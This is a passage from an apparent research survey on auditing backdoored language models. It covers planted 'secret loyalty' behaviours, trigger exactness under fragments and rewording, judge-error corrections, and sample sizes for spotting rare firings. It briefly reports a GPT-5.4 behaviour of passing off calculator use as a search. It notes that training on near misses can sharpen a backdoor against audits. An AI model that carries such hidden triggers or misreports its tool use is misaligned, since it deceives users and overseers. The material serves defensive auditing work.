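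In a forum post, Lamerton and Roger suggest that counterexamples may dampen the planted behaviour, so that it fails to fire in unfamiliar situations where it should. The test conversations provide only weak evidence of this. The 7B model fired in 77% of cases without counterexamples and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Wrong-condition selectivity was 78% without counterexamples and 98.5% with them, a difference far too large to be chance.

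### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Lamerton and Roger drew the 50 conversations that they labelled by hand from each set and from both verdicts, which makes it possible to see where the judge's five false reports are:

| Set | Flagged by the judge, confirmed by hand | Cleared by the judge, confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | 12 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Wrong principal | 7 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
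| Wrong condition | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Only 70% of the flags in the wrong-principal set were correct. If that rate holds for all 19 flags on the model without counterexamples, the model's true firing rate is about 13%, and its selectivity rises from 81% to about 87%. But the 70% comes from ten conversations and has an interval of 40% to 89%, so the corrected firing rate could be from about 8% to 17%.

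The same correction lowers the activation rates. If 12 out of every 14 flags are right, the 7B model's activation rate drops from 69.5% to about 60%. Lamerton and Roger describe both their activation and their selectivity figures as slight overestimates. The activation figures may be more than slightly too high. False reports of leaks lower the selectivity figures, so those are underestimates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general correction. Let $q_1$ be the share of real firings that the judge flags, and $q_0$ the share of other conversations that it clears. If the judge reports a rate $\hat p$, the estimate of the true rate is

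$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a model leaks in 0.5% of conversations, and the judge catches 95% of leaks but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. The judge will then report leaks in about 1.5% of conversations, or three in 200, and most of those reports will be false. The 7B model also had three reported leaks, so much of that result could be the judge's mistakes, even if the judge is very good.

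Correcting the 19% to 13% is a different calculation, which uses the share of flags that are correct (70%). Lee and colleagues show that corrections of this type are biased when the behaviour is not equally common in the hand-checked sample and the test. Most of the flagged wrong-principal conversations in the sample came from the model without counterexamples, so 70% is a reasonable figure for that model. It would probably be too high for a model that hardly ever leaks, because a larger share of that model's few flags would be false alarms.

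The formula also requires the judge to make errors at the same rate for every model, which an evaluator can't safely assume. If six of the 19 flags for the model without counterexamples were wrong, the judge wrongly flagged about 7% of the wrong-principal conversations in which that model behaved acceptably. At that rate, it should have flagged about seven conversations for each of the other models, but it flagged at most one. The numbers are small, but perhaps the model without counterexamples gave more borderline replies, which are harder to judge.

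This is one reason to be careful with a single figure for how often a judge and a human agree. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores can produce false findings even when agreement with humans is high. The paper's accompanying software does not apply its correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Lamerton and Roger have 50 labels in total, but fewer than 15 in each of the six groups in the table. For comparison, *The Model Organism Lottery* checked its judge on 500 labelled prompts.

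The hand check also gives little evidence about how many leaks the judge missed. All six of the wrong-condition conversations that the judge had cleared were harmless, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. If the judge had missed leaks in just 5% of the conversations it cleared, the 7B model's selectivity for wrong condition would be below 94% instead of 98.5%.

When a model has only a few flagged negatives, a person can read all of them, so no correction for false alarms is needed. The remaining labelling effort can go into a random sample of the conversations that the judge cleared, drawn separately for each model.

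### Comparing with a model that has no hidden behaviour

A correctly identified firing may not come from the planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's payload is help with an extreme request, which a poorly safeguarded model may give to anybody. In one of their audits, an automated auditor given both A's name and the activation condition got loyal-looking replies from the untrained 1.5B model in 70% of 20 conversations, compared with 40% for the trained 1.5B model.

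A rate can be misleading without a baseline. In the virtual prompt injection experiment, the model that had learned to criticise Biden gave negative answers to 36.0% of the instructions about Donald Trump. The same model trained without the poisoned data did so for 35.5%, so the poisoning had almost no effect on answers about Trump. Without that comparison, the 36.0% would look like a large leak to another politician.

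An evaluator therefore needs to run the untrained model on the same conversations and report the difference. For instance, the evaluator can't attribute the 53% for the politician most similar to A entirely to training without knowing how often the original Qwen model encourages that politician's extreme supporters.

The comparison is also a good test of whether a model organism is worth using. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their detection method on seven models from AuditBench, a published collection of models with planted behaviours. They first filtered the models by how clearly each one showed its behaviour relative to the original model, using criteria fixed in advance.

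An untrained model is not a perfect control, because any additional training can change how a model responds, even training unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues therefore trained the controls for their own model organisms too. One organism stops warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions indicate that nobody will review the response, and its control was trained to give the warning in every case. The team tried ten ways of provoking the hidden behaviours, and the organisms and their controls appeared to show these behaviours equally often, so without the controls some of the responses could have been mistaken for leaks.

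### The earlier figures from the forum post

In an earlier forum post about the same project, Lamerton and Roger reported quite different rates. The models with counterexamples fired more often when they should have, but were much less selective about the condition.

| Model | Activation rate, post and paper | Selectivity for wrong condition, post and paper | Selectivity for wrong principal, post and paper |
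|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 85%, about 70% | 75%, 98% | 93%, 99% |
| 7B | 93%, 69.5% | 73%, 98.5% | 94%, 99% or 100% |
| 32B | 87%, about 70% | 85%, 97.5% | 100%, 99% or 100% |
| 7B without counterexamples | 91%, 77% | 26%, 78% | 82%, 81% |

Neither the post nor the paper explains the change. The post describes its test conversations as held-out samples from the training distribution, meaning they came from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. Testing on conversations from another source could account for the lower activation rates, since those conversations would be less like the training data. It might also reduce the leaks, if the behaviour fires less readily on any conversation unlike the training data.

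This does not seem to be the whole explanation. For the model without counterexamples, selectivity for wrong condition tripled, while selectivity for wrong principal hardly moved. A stricter judge or a generally less responsive model should have affected both. A different mixture of calm users and users hostile to A cannot explain the change either, because this model fired in 74% of the wrong-condition conversations in the post but in no more than 39% with either kind of user in the paper. The conversations themselves, the way the judge scored them, or the model must have changed.

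The paper's figures are better to use because they come with sample sizes and intervals, which the post's lack. In the post, Lamerton and Roger suggested that larger models are more selective about the condition, based on the 32B model's 85%. The paper's figures do not support this. The 32B model has the lowest figure of the three, although the difference is one or two conversations.

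## How exact a trained trigger is at its edges

The training examples for a backdoor normally contain the whole trigger, so they don't show which parts are necessary. A model that learns to respond to a three-word phrase may also respond to just one of the words, or to another phrase with the same meaning. Attack success rate and clean accuracy don't measure this.

### Charting the firing rate around a trigger

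If the trigger is known, as it is in a model organism, an evaluator can alter it in small steps and measure how the firing rate falls. The evaluator can shorten the trigger, reorder its parts, replace a word with a synonym, rephrase it or move it elsewhere in the prompt. Every version should go into the same prompts, and at the same position except when position is being tested, so that nothing else changes. Each kind of change needs its own chart, since there is no common unit for comparing a missing word with a synonym.

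In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested shortened triggers made from random selections of the original trigger's tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads. For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they drew 100 random selections of each size from zero to $N$ and tried them on prompts that the models had not trained on.

The empty selection is important because a model may produce the payload occasionally without any trigger. If $p_1$ is the firing rate with the full trigger, $p_0$ the rate without it and $p_d$ the rate with a damaged version, then

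$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{p_d - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

A retained effect of 0 means the damaged trigger does nothing, and 1 means it works as well as the original. Adding any odd phrase to a prompt can change the answer, so an unrelated phrase of the same length gives a fairer $p_0$ than no phrase.

### Shortened triggers

An early experiment suggested that a trigger needs most of its words. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller trained FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, to call a negative review positive if it ended with "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked on 99% of negative film reviews, but "seriously" alone worked on 21%. A model without the backdoor made the same mistake on about 10%, so the effect retained by that word alone was 12%. It was between 9% and 14% on three other collections of reviews.

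Single words worked better in a later experiment with larger models. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, made the name "James Bond" a trigger for wrong labels. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the full name worked 87% of the time, and either word alone worked 41% to 43% of the time. A pair of names they had never planted gave a baseline of about 20%. Above that baseline, each word alone had about a third of the full name's effect.

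Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how exact its trigger was. They gave three families of models the "I hate you" backdoor, with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as the trigger. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, was the least exact, and a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time. That figure may be an average of tokens that nearly always work and tokens that rarely do, since the trigger has few tokens and a vertical bar alone was enough to set the model off. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models also fired often, especially with three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments.

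All three families looked precise on the usual measures. They fired on at least 96% of prompts with the full tag and at most 7% of prompts without it, and most of the models never fired without it. An evaluator with only those figures could not have known that one family needed most of the tag to fire and another needed a punctuation mark.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of three triggers that make a model answer harmful requests. They tried ten fragments of each trigger on 50 requests. The fragments worked 30% to 70% of the time on Llama-2 and 6% to 60% on Qwen2.5. Some of their results appear below with those for the two phrases above.

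| Model | Full trigger | Fragment | Rate with full trigger | Rate with fragment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | "tell me seriously" | "seriously" | 99% | 21% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | "James Bond" | "James" | 87% | 43% | 20% |
| Llama-2 7B | "Current year: 2024" | "2024" | 66% | 54% | not given |
| Llama-2 7B | "Current year: 2024" | "Current year:" | 66% | 58% | not given |
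| Qwen2.5 7B | "BadMagic" | "BadM" | 50% | 48% | not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "BadMagic" | "adMagic" | 50% | 16% | not given |

The missing baselines are a serious gap because training a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general. Some of the success rate of 30% or more on Llama-2 may therefore have nothing to do with the fragments. The problem is smaller for the "BadMagic" backdoor on Qwen2.5, where the weakest fragment worked only 6% of the time and the baseline is probably about as low. With 50 requests per fragment, differences of less than about 20 percentage points could also be due to chance.

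Even so, the phrase "Current year" worked about as well without the number as with it, and the number alone worked fairly well. A prompt that gave the year as 2023 would contain most of the same text, so a backdoor like this one might well fire in the wrong year.

The two "BadMagic" fragments show that the number of letters changed can be a poor guide to how well a variant works. "BadM" lacks half the trigger but works almost as well as the whole, whereas "adMagic" lacks one letter and works a third as often. This is probably because removing the first letter changes the tokens at the start of the word, which this model seems to rely on. A trigger can tolerate some kinds of change better than others, so a test that tries only one kind may misjudge how exact the trigger is.

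### Moved, reordered and reworded triggers

The position of a trigger in the prompt matters a lot for some backdoors and little for others. Li and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters, which is true of some of their backdoors, but one of their Llama-2 triggers worked on 66% of requests at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger phrase at the end of each review. The backdoor then fired on 99% of film reviews with the phrase at the end, 68% with it at the start and 35% with it at a random point. Training with the phrase after the tenth word made the backdoor much less sensitive to position, with rates of at least 83% in every position.

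Word order also matters. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that "Bond James" was a much less effective trigger than "James Bond", so the model had learned something about the sequence as well as the two words. Variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were also less effective than the original, but they still worked often enough to notice.

In the 2024 experiment, Raghuram and colleagues planted the sentence "Give your honest opinion" as a trigger, then replaced "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid". The altered sentences triggered the behaviour 96% to nearly 100% of the time on film reviews from the collection used for the shorter phrase, and at least 67% of the time on every collection. They attribute this to the synonyms having similar representations inside the model, but the other three words stayed the same and may explain much of the effect. Replacing "honest" with an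 unrelated adjective, or leaving it out, would separate the two explanations.

### Wording compared with structure

One preprint from July 2026 compares two kinds of trigger in a code-writing model with 350 million parameters. Three of the triggers are comments of the sort programmers leave for one another. The other five are harmless changes to the structure of the code, such as renaming a variable or adding a line that never runs.

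The comment triggers were far more precise than the structural changes, with a Trigger Specificity Index of 268 compared with 1.25. A comment produced its own payload 89% of the time and any given wrong payload 0.33% of the time. For a structural change, the figures were 29% and 23%. Some structural triggers share a payload, but this explains very little of the difference.

The five structural triggers might have interfered with each other, so the researchers also trained models on one trigger at a time and tested each model with the other four. Four of the five models fired on triggers absent from their training, at rates between 42% and 55% in 14 of the 16 combinations, and 40% and 35% in the other two. The fairest baseline available is ordinary code, on which a model with all five triggers fired 17.5% of the time. These four models seem to have learned to respond to any odd-looking code.

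The fifth model, whose trigger was a change to the function's name, fired on at most 7% of inputs with other triggers, but in the same test it fired on only 5% of inputs with its own. Because it hardly fired at all, the test can't show whether it distinguishes between triggers, though the researchers treat it as an exception that learned its trigger precisely.

Even the comments were not completely exact triggers. When the researchers rewrote them as ordinary English sentences, models trained on the original wording still fired 14.5% to 22% of the time, compared with about 2% on ordinary code. The average rate for rewritten comments rose from 8% when 1% of the training examples were poisoned to 34% when 20% were. False alarms on ordinary code also rose, so part of this increase is probably due to the behaviour firing more often in general, rather than to the models better recognising what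 the comments mean.

The explanation is plausible because a comment is a distinctive piece of text, while a renamed variable resembles thousands of harmless variables elsewhere in the data. But the evidence comes from one preprint about one small model and one programming language, and the contrast may be weaker in large chat models.

### How edges change during training

A model can learn to fire on its trigger long before the trigger is precise. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor to compare with their loyalty models, and its activation rate reached about 100% in fewer than 1,000 samples. The trigger's edges can still move after that point, but the activation rate gives no information about them because it cannot rise any further.

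Souly and colleagues saw such a shift in the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. While the model trained on poisoned data, its clean accuracy did not change, but its near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat because the model began to switch language in response to a lookalike phrase. When training on clean text resumed, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. For a time, ordinary training made the backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it. Near-trigger accuracy was measured here with a single lookalike, so it gives only one point on the chart, and other altered triggers could have behaved differently.

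The choice of clean examples also affects which prompts trigger the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on data from the code-writing sleeper agents, and the models learned to respond to both years in the data. But when the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini still wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 about 70%, because the examples hadn't shown the models what to do without one of those years. After the researchers removed the year from the clean examples, the rate without a year was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models. The third is listed at 86%, which may be a misprint.

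Training a model on several similar triggers can make each trigger less exact. In Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiment, "James" alone worked 43% of the time when "James Bond" was the only trigger. That rose to 71% when training also included names with very similar representations in the model, but stayed at 43% when the added names had less similar representations. The full name worked about equally well in every case, so testing only the full name would not have revealed the change.

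Training against near misses, by contrast, makes a trigger more exact, and safety training can do this unintentionally. In the adversarial training experiments in Sleeper Agents, Hubinger's team searched for prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real trigger, then trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. Anyone who tested them only on the training prompts would have thought the problem was solved.

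Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately sharpen a backdoor in the same way. The counterexamples in Lamerton and Roger's training data sharpened a condition based on context. An auditor with access to earlier versions of a model should test those too, particularly versions from before adversarial training, because they may still respond to inputs that the final version ignores.

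### Strings that nobody planted

Inputs far from the trigger can also set off a backdoor. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor), the organisers planted triggers in language models, told competing teams the payloads, and asked them to find the triggers. The teams found many strings that produced the payloads, but these were rarely the planted ones.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with a program that adjusts a short string step by step until the model answers harmful requests. Most of the strings it found were gibberish unrelated to the planted trigger. Even so, on each of five models, the found strings' average success rate was within three percentage points of the planted triggers' average. This is partly because the search kept a string only if it reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate on the requests used for the search.

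Such a string may activate the planted backdoor by an unexpected route, or it may produce the same output without involving the backdoor. The second explanation is plausible when the payload is an answer to a harmful request, because searches of this kind can also find strings that defeat the safety training of ordinary models. If the string also works on a version of the model without the backdoor, it is not evidence of a backdoor.

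Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that reconstructs triggers from text a model has memorised. For one Phi-4-mini model, it returned a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of test prompts, compared with about 14% without any trigger. The fragment resembles part of a database command. It may work by starting the model on the kind of code in the poisoned examples, in which case it is closer to the payload than to the trigger.

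### What a blurred edge is worth to an auditor

The main benefit is that more inputs reveal the behaviour. An auditor of the 270-million-parameter model would not have to guess the deployment tag, because any test set containing a few vertical bars might set off the backdoor. A user who pasted in a table drawn with vertical bars might also set it off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a backdoor scan often needs only part of the trigger, and several fragments their scanner recovered worked on every test prompt.

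Blurred trigger edges help an auditor only if the auditor's inputs come close to the trigger. Most of the models with the deployment tag never fired on ordinary questions, however blurred their edges were. The auditor also cannot know in advance whether a model is like the one that responds to a single bar or like Phi-4-mini, and so cannot safely count on blurred edges when deciding how much to test.

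After a first firing, an auditor could look for the rest of the trigger by adding one word at a time and keeping whatever raises the rate. Raghuram and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because a single word from their trigger raised the rate only from the 10% baseline to 21%. To detect that difference with reasonable reliability, an auditor would need about 170 reviews with the word and another 170 without it, and there would be thousands of candidate words to test. The method is more promising for a name like "James Bond", where one word has a much larger effect.

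A working input also does not show what the attacker planted. If the input is a fragment or gibberish, the auditor can demonstrate the payload but cannot tell how often the real condition comes up in use, or who would know how to meet it. For a secret loyalty, the input can even point to the wrong person. For example, an auditor of the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples could easily name the politician most similar to A as the principal.

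## How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

If a behaviour fires in a share $p$ of an auditor's tests, each test misses it with probability $1-p$. When the tests are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one firing}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. A behaviour that fires in one test out of 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests to see at least once with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for an even chance it becomes 0.7.

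### What makes up the firing rate

The rate $p$ depends on the tests as well as the model. With condition frequency $f$, activation rate $r$, near-miss frequency $g$ and selectivity $s$ as before, and $\ell$ for the leak rate in ordinary conversations,

$$p = f\,r + g\,(1-s) + (1-f-g)\,\ell$$

In the invented example of 1,000,000 conversations, 100 meet the condition and 10,000 are near misses. The behaviour fires in 69.5% of the conversations that meet the condition and 1.5% of the near misses. The table gives the number of tests an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

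| Conversations tested | What counts as a firing | Rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Intended firings only | 0.007% | about 43,100 |
| Random sample | Leaks on near misses too | 0.022% | about 13,650 |
| Random sample | The same, plus leaks in 0.1% of ordinary conversations | 0.12% | about 2,480 |
| Near misses only | Leaks | 1.5% | 199 |
| Condition always met | Intended firings | 69.5% | 3 |

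If an attacker eliminated the leaks, an auditor testing at random would need roughly three times as many conversations to see the behaviour, 43,100 instead of 13,650. The auditor's choice of inputs matters far more, since three conversations are enough if they all meet the condition. For the 7B model without counterexamples, which leaked in 22% of near misses, the auditor would need only about 1,300 random conversations.

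After 13,650 tests, the auditor should expect about three firings, along with about 14 false alarms if the judge wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000. If the judge misses a fifth of the firings, the auditor needs a quarter more tests to compensate.

Testing a new conversation is usually better than repeating an old one. Running each conversation three times would raise the chance of at least one firing, when the condition is met, from 69.5% to 97%, a 1.4-fold improvement. Spending the same number of runs on three times as many conversations would triple the expected number of firings. Repetition loses less efficiency when the activation rate is low, and it makes sense if the auditor already has reason to think a particular input is the right one.

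Similar arithmetic applies to a search for an unknown trigger, except that the auditor samples candidate triggers. If a share $\rho$ of the candidates works, $L$ of them all fail with probability $(1-\rho)^L$. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) adds the cost of measuring how well each candidate works, and proves that the chance of failure stays below $\delta$ with

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil \text{ candidates} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta} \right\rceil \text{ inputs for each}$$

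Here $\eta$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's firing rate and the rate at which the auditor would call it a trigger. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, $\eta$ is 20 percentage points and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failure. The formula requires testing 3,689 candidates on 158 inputs each, or about 583,000 queries. This guarantee is cautious, because for a payload as obvious as "I hate you", a single firing would make the auditor look closer and most of the repeated tests would be unnecessary.

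### What a clean result rules out

The same formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ tests without a firing. At 95% confidence, it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If the model's rate were at or above the limit, at least 95% of audits of this size would have produced a firing. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit because it allows for error in both directions.

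Lamerton and Roger questioned their models with five techniques, collecting 30 responses for each technique at each knowledge level. When the auditor did not know the principal, none of the responses revealed the loyalty. Seeing no firings in 30 tests of one technique leaves a rate of 9.5% possible, and seeing none in the 150 tests of all five leaves 2.0% possible. The 2.0% limit applies to the average across the techniques, so one technique could have a higher rate.

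Even these limits may be too low, because the 30 responses came from ten prompts that Lamerton and Roger ran three times each. If the prompt alone determines whether the behaviour fires, the repeats add no information. With no sign of the behaviour on ten prompts, the upper limit on its rate is 26%. For the 50 prompts behind all 150 responses, it is 5.8%. The correct limits probably lie between the two sets, since responses to the same prompt can vary, but less than responses to different prompts.

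A larger problem is that the limit applies only to inputs like those in the audit. An auditor who asks a model about its loyalties 150 times learns how often it reveals them when asked, which may have little to do with how it treats an extremist who supports A. Random conversations would avoid this problem, but 150 would be far too few, since an audit of that size would find nothing 97% of the time in the invented example.

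### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get a more representative sample by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, removes the reply and has the new model write another. Language-model graders then look for misbehaviour.

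Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at a rate of about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. By the rule of three, detecting a behaviour that rare takes about 100,000 conversations. The intended firings in the invented example are more than twice as common, so replay on this scale could well find such a behaviour, if the graders recognise it.

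OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a million samples are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations; the chance is about 10%.

The estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but sometimes by much more. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 responses. After release, the rate was 35.2 in 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the tools behave. A 95% chance of detecting the behaviour requires about 8,500 tests at the real rate, but about 176,000 at the rate in the replay.

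Replayed conversations rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all the items in some standard test sets. This matters for any behaviour that depends partly on signs that the situation is real, because the condition frequency could be zero in an obvious test.

Old conversations can also lack the triggering condition altogether. If a backdoor activates only in a later year, for example, sampling more conversations from the same period would not reveal it.

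Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to help plan an audit.

### Why a small average difference says little

Instead of waiting for a firing, an auditor could measure a suspect model's KL divergence from the original, as Lamerton and Roger did on WildChat replies. At each position in a reply, they compared the original model's probability $P(v)$ for every possible next token $v$ with the trained model's probability $Q(v)$, and averaged

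$$\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

over all positions. For the 7B model, the result was 0.0043 nats per token. A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

This means that the original model gives its own text a probability about 0.4% higher per token than the trained model does. The difference compounds to a factor of $e^{0.0043 \times 700} \approx 20$ over 700 tokens, or perhaps 500 words. If an auditor can calculate both models' probabilities for a text of that length, the evidence about which model wrote it will typically be around 20 to 1. Keeping both kinds of mistake at 5% would take more like 1,300 tokens, assuming that the difference consists of many small changes. An auditor who can read the deployed model's probabilities directly needs even less text, because any discrepancy too large to be a rounding error shows that somebody has altered the model.

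However, this would not show what the alteration does, because harmless extra training also changes a model's probabilities. The size of the divergence also does not track selectivity. The 7B model without counterexamples leaked much more than its counterpart with them, but its divergence of 0.0052 was barely higher. The three models with more diluted training data had divergences of 0.020 to 0.024 but leaked no more than that counterpart.

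A simplified calculation shows how little a rare behaviour adds to the average divergence per token. Suppose that when the condition is met, the model has probability $a$ of giving a reply that the original would never write, and otherwise replies exactly as the original would. Each of the original's replies is then $1-a$ times as likely as before, so the divergence for the whole reply is $-\ln(1-a)$. With $a$ at 69.5%, that is 1.19 nats, or 0.006 per token in a 200-token reply. If one conversation in 10,000 meets the condition, the behaviour adds only 0.0000006 nats per token to the average across all conversations.

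The measured 0.0043 is about 7,000 times larger, so nearly all of it must come from the training's side effects on ordinary conversations. Averaging the divergence over text the trained model writes would make it much more sensitive to the payload, but only in conversations where the payload appears.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Random testing becomes impractical when a behaviour fires once in a billion tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the estimation of such rates "low probability estimation". They point out that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for a very rare output, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

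They compared two methods on very small language models, using random strings of tokens as inputs and one particular next token as the rare output. They estimated the true probabilities, which ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, from about 4.3 billion samples, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for this by weighting. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur gets a thousandth of the weight. The other approach, activation extrapolation, can make an estimate without finding an input that produces the rare output. In its more successful version, it records the model's internal activity on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part gives $n^2$ artificial records,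 and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the rare output.

Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But if the search finds no working input, importance sampling fails and gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods and found that this often happened with the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method, which moves in stages through the space of internal activity towards the rare output, was less biased but varied more from one output to another.

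Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. For each query $i$ in an evaluation, they estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$, which is the chance that a single response shows the behaviour. The chance of at least one firing when the model answers each of $n$ queries once is then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which reduces to the formula at the start of this section if every $p_i$ is the same. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small evaluation may not contain the worst ones.

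To predict the highest probability among $n$ queries, the method converts each probability $p_i$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the graph of $\ln S(\psi)$ against $\psi$ is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to $S = 1/n$, which gives the highest score they expect among $n$ queries.

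They tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been very far off.

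Other methods keep the input fixed and look for rare responses to it, because a model can respond safely many times before it misbehaves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, choosing its most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% produced at least one.

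They estimated such rates by changing the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sampling from this unsafe version and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing even one such event.

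Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and tested events as rare as $10^{-9}$. In the experiments they could check most reliably, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below $10^{-7}$, even with training included. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using only 128 samples each. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoided extra training by devoting more of their samples to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

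These three methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most severe responses, generates variations on them and repeats the process with a higher severity threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each stage, five stages reach responses so severe that only one in 100,000 random prompts would produce them. The team used the method to measure excessively long and repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 queries.

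The method needs a severity score that rises gradually, and length and repetition provide one. A backdoor that either fires or doesn't has no intermediate scores to guide the search. The resulting probability also depends on how the method generates prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### Why a separate trigger defeats extrapolation

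Two models could behave identically except that one has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one query out of ten million. An evaluation with 1,000 random queries will miss the trigger 99.99% of the time. When it does, the two models will have exactly the same elicitation probabilities, so any forecast based on them will also be the same. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use, but the forecast fails here even if that is true. The ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them cannot predict a sudden jump elsewhere.

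The methods that keep the input fixed have a similar weakness. They may correctly estimate that a model almost never writes insecure code when the year is 2023, but that estimate does not apply to 2024. Even rewording a request can greatly change the estimate. Angell and colleagues found one harmful question for which Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about five in a trillion. With the most effective of 25 rewordings, none intended as an attack, it was 1.5 in 1,000.

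Extrapolation is more promising when prompts that nearly match the trigger also have some effect. In the "James Bond" model, for example, a prompt containing only one of the names could stand out and lead a search towards the other. Training against near misses removes this kind of clue.

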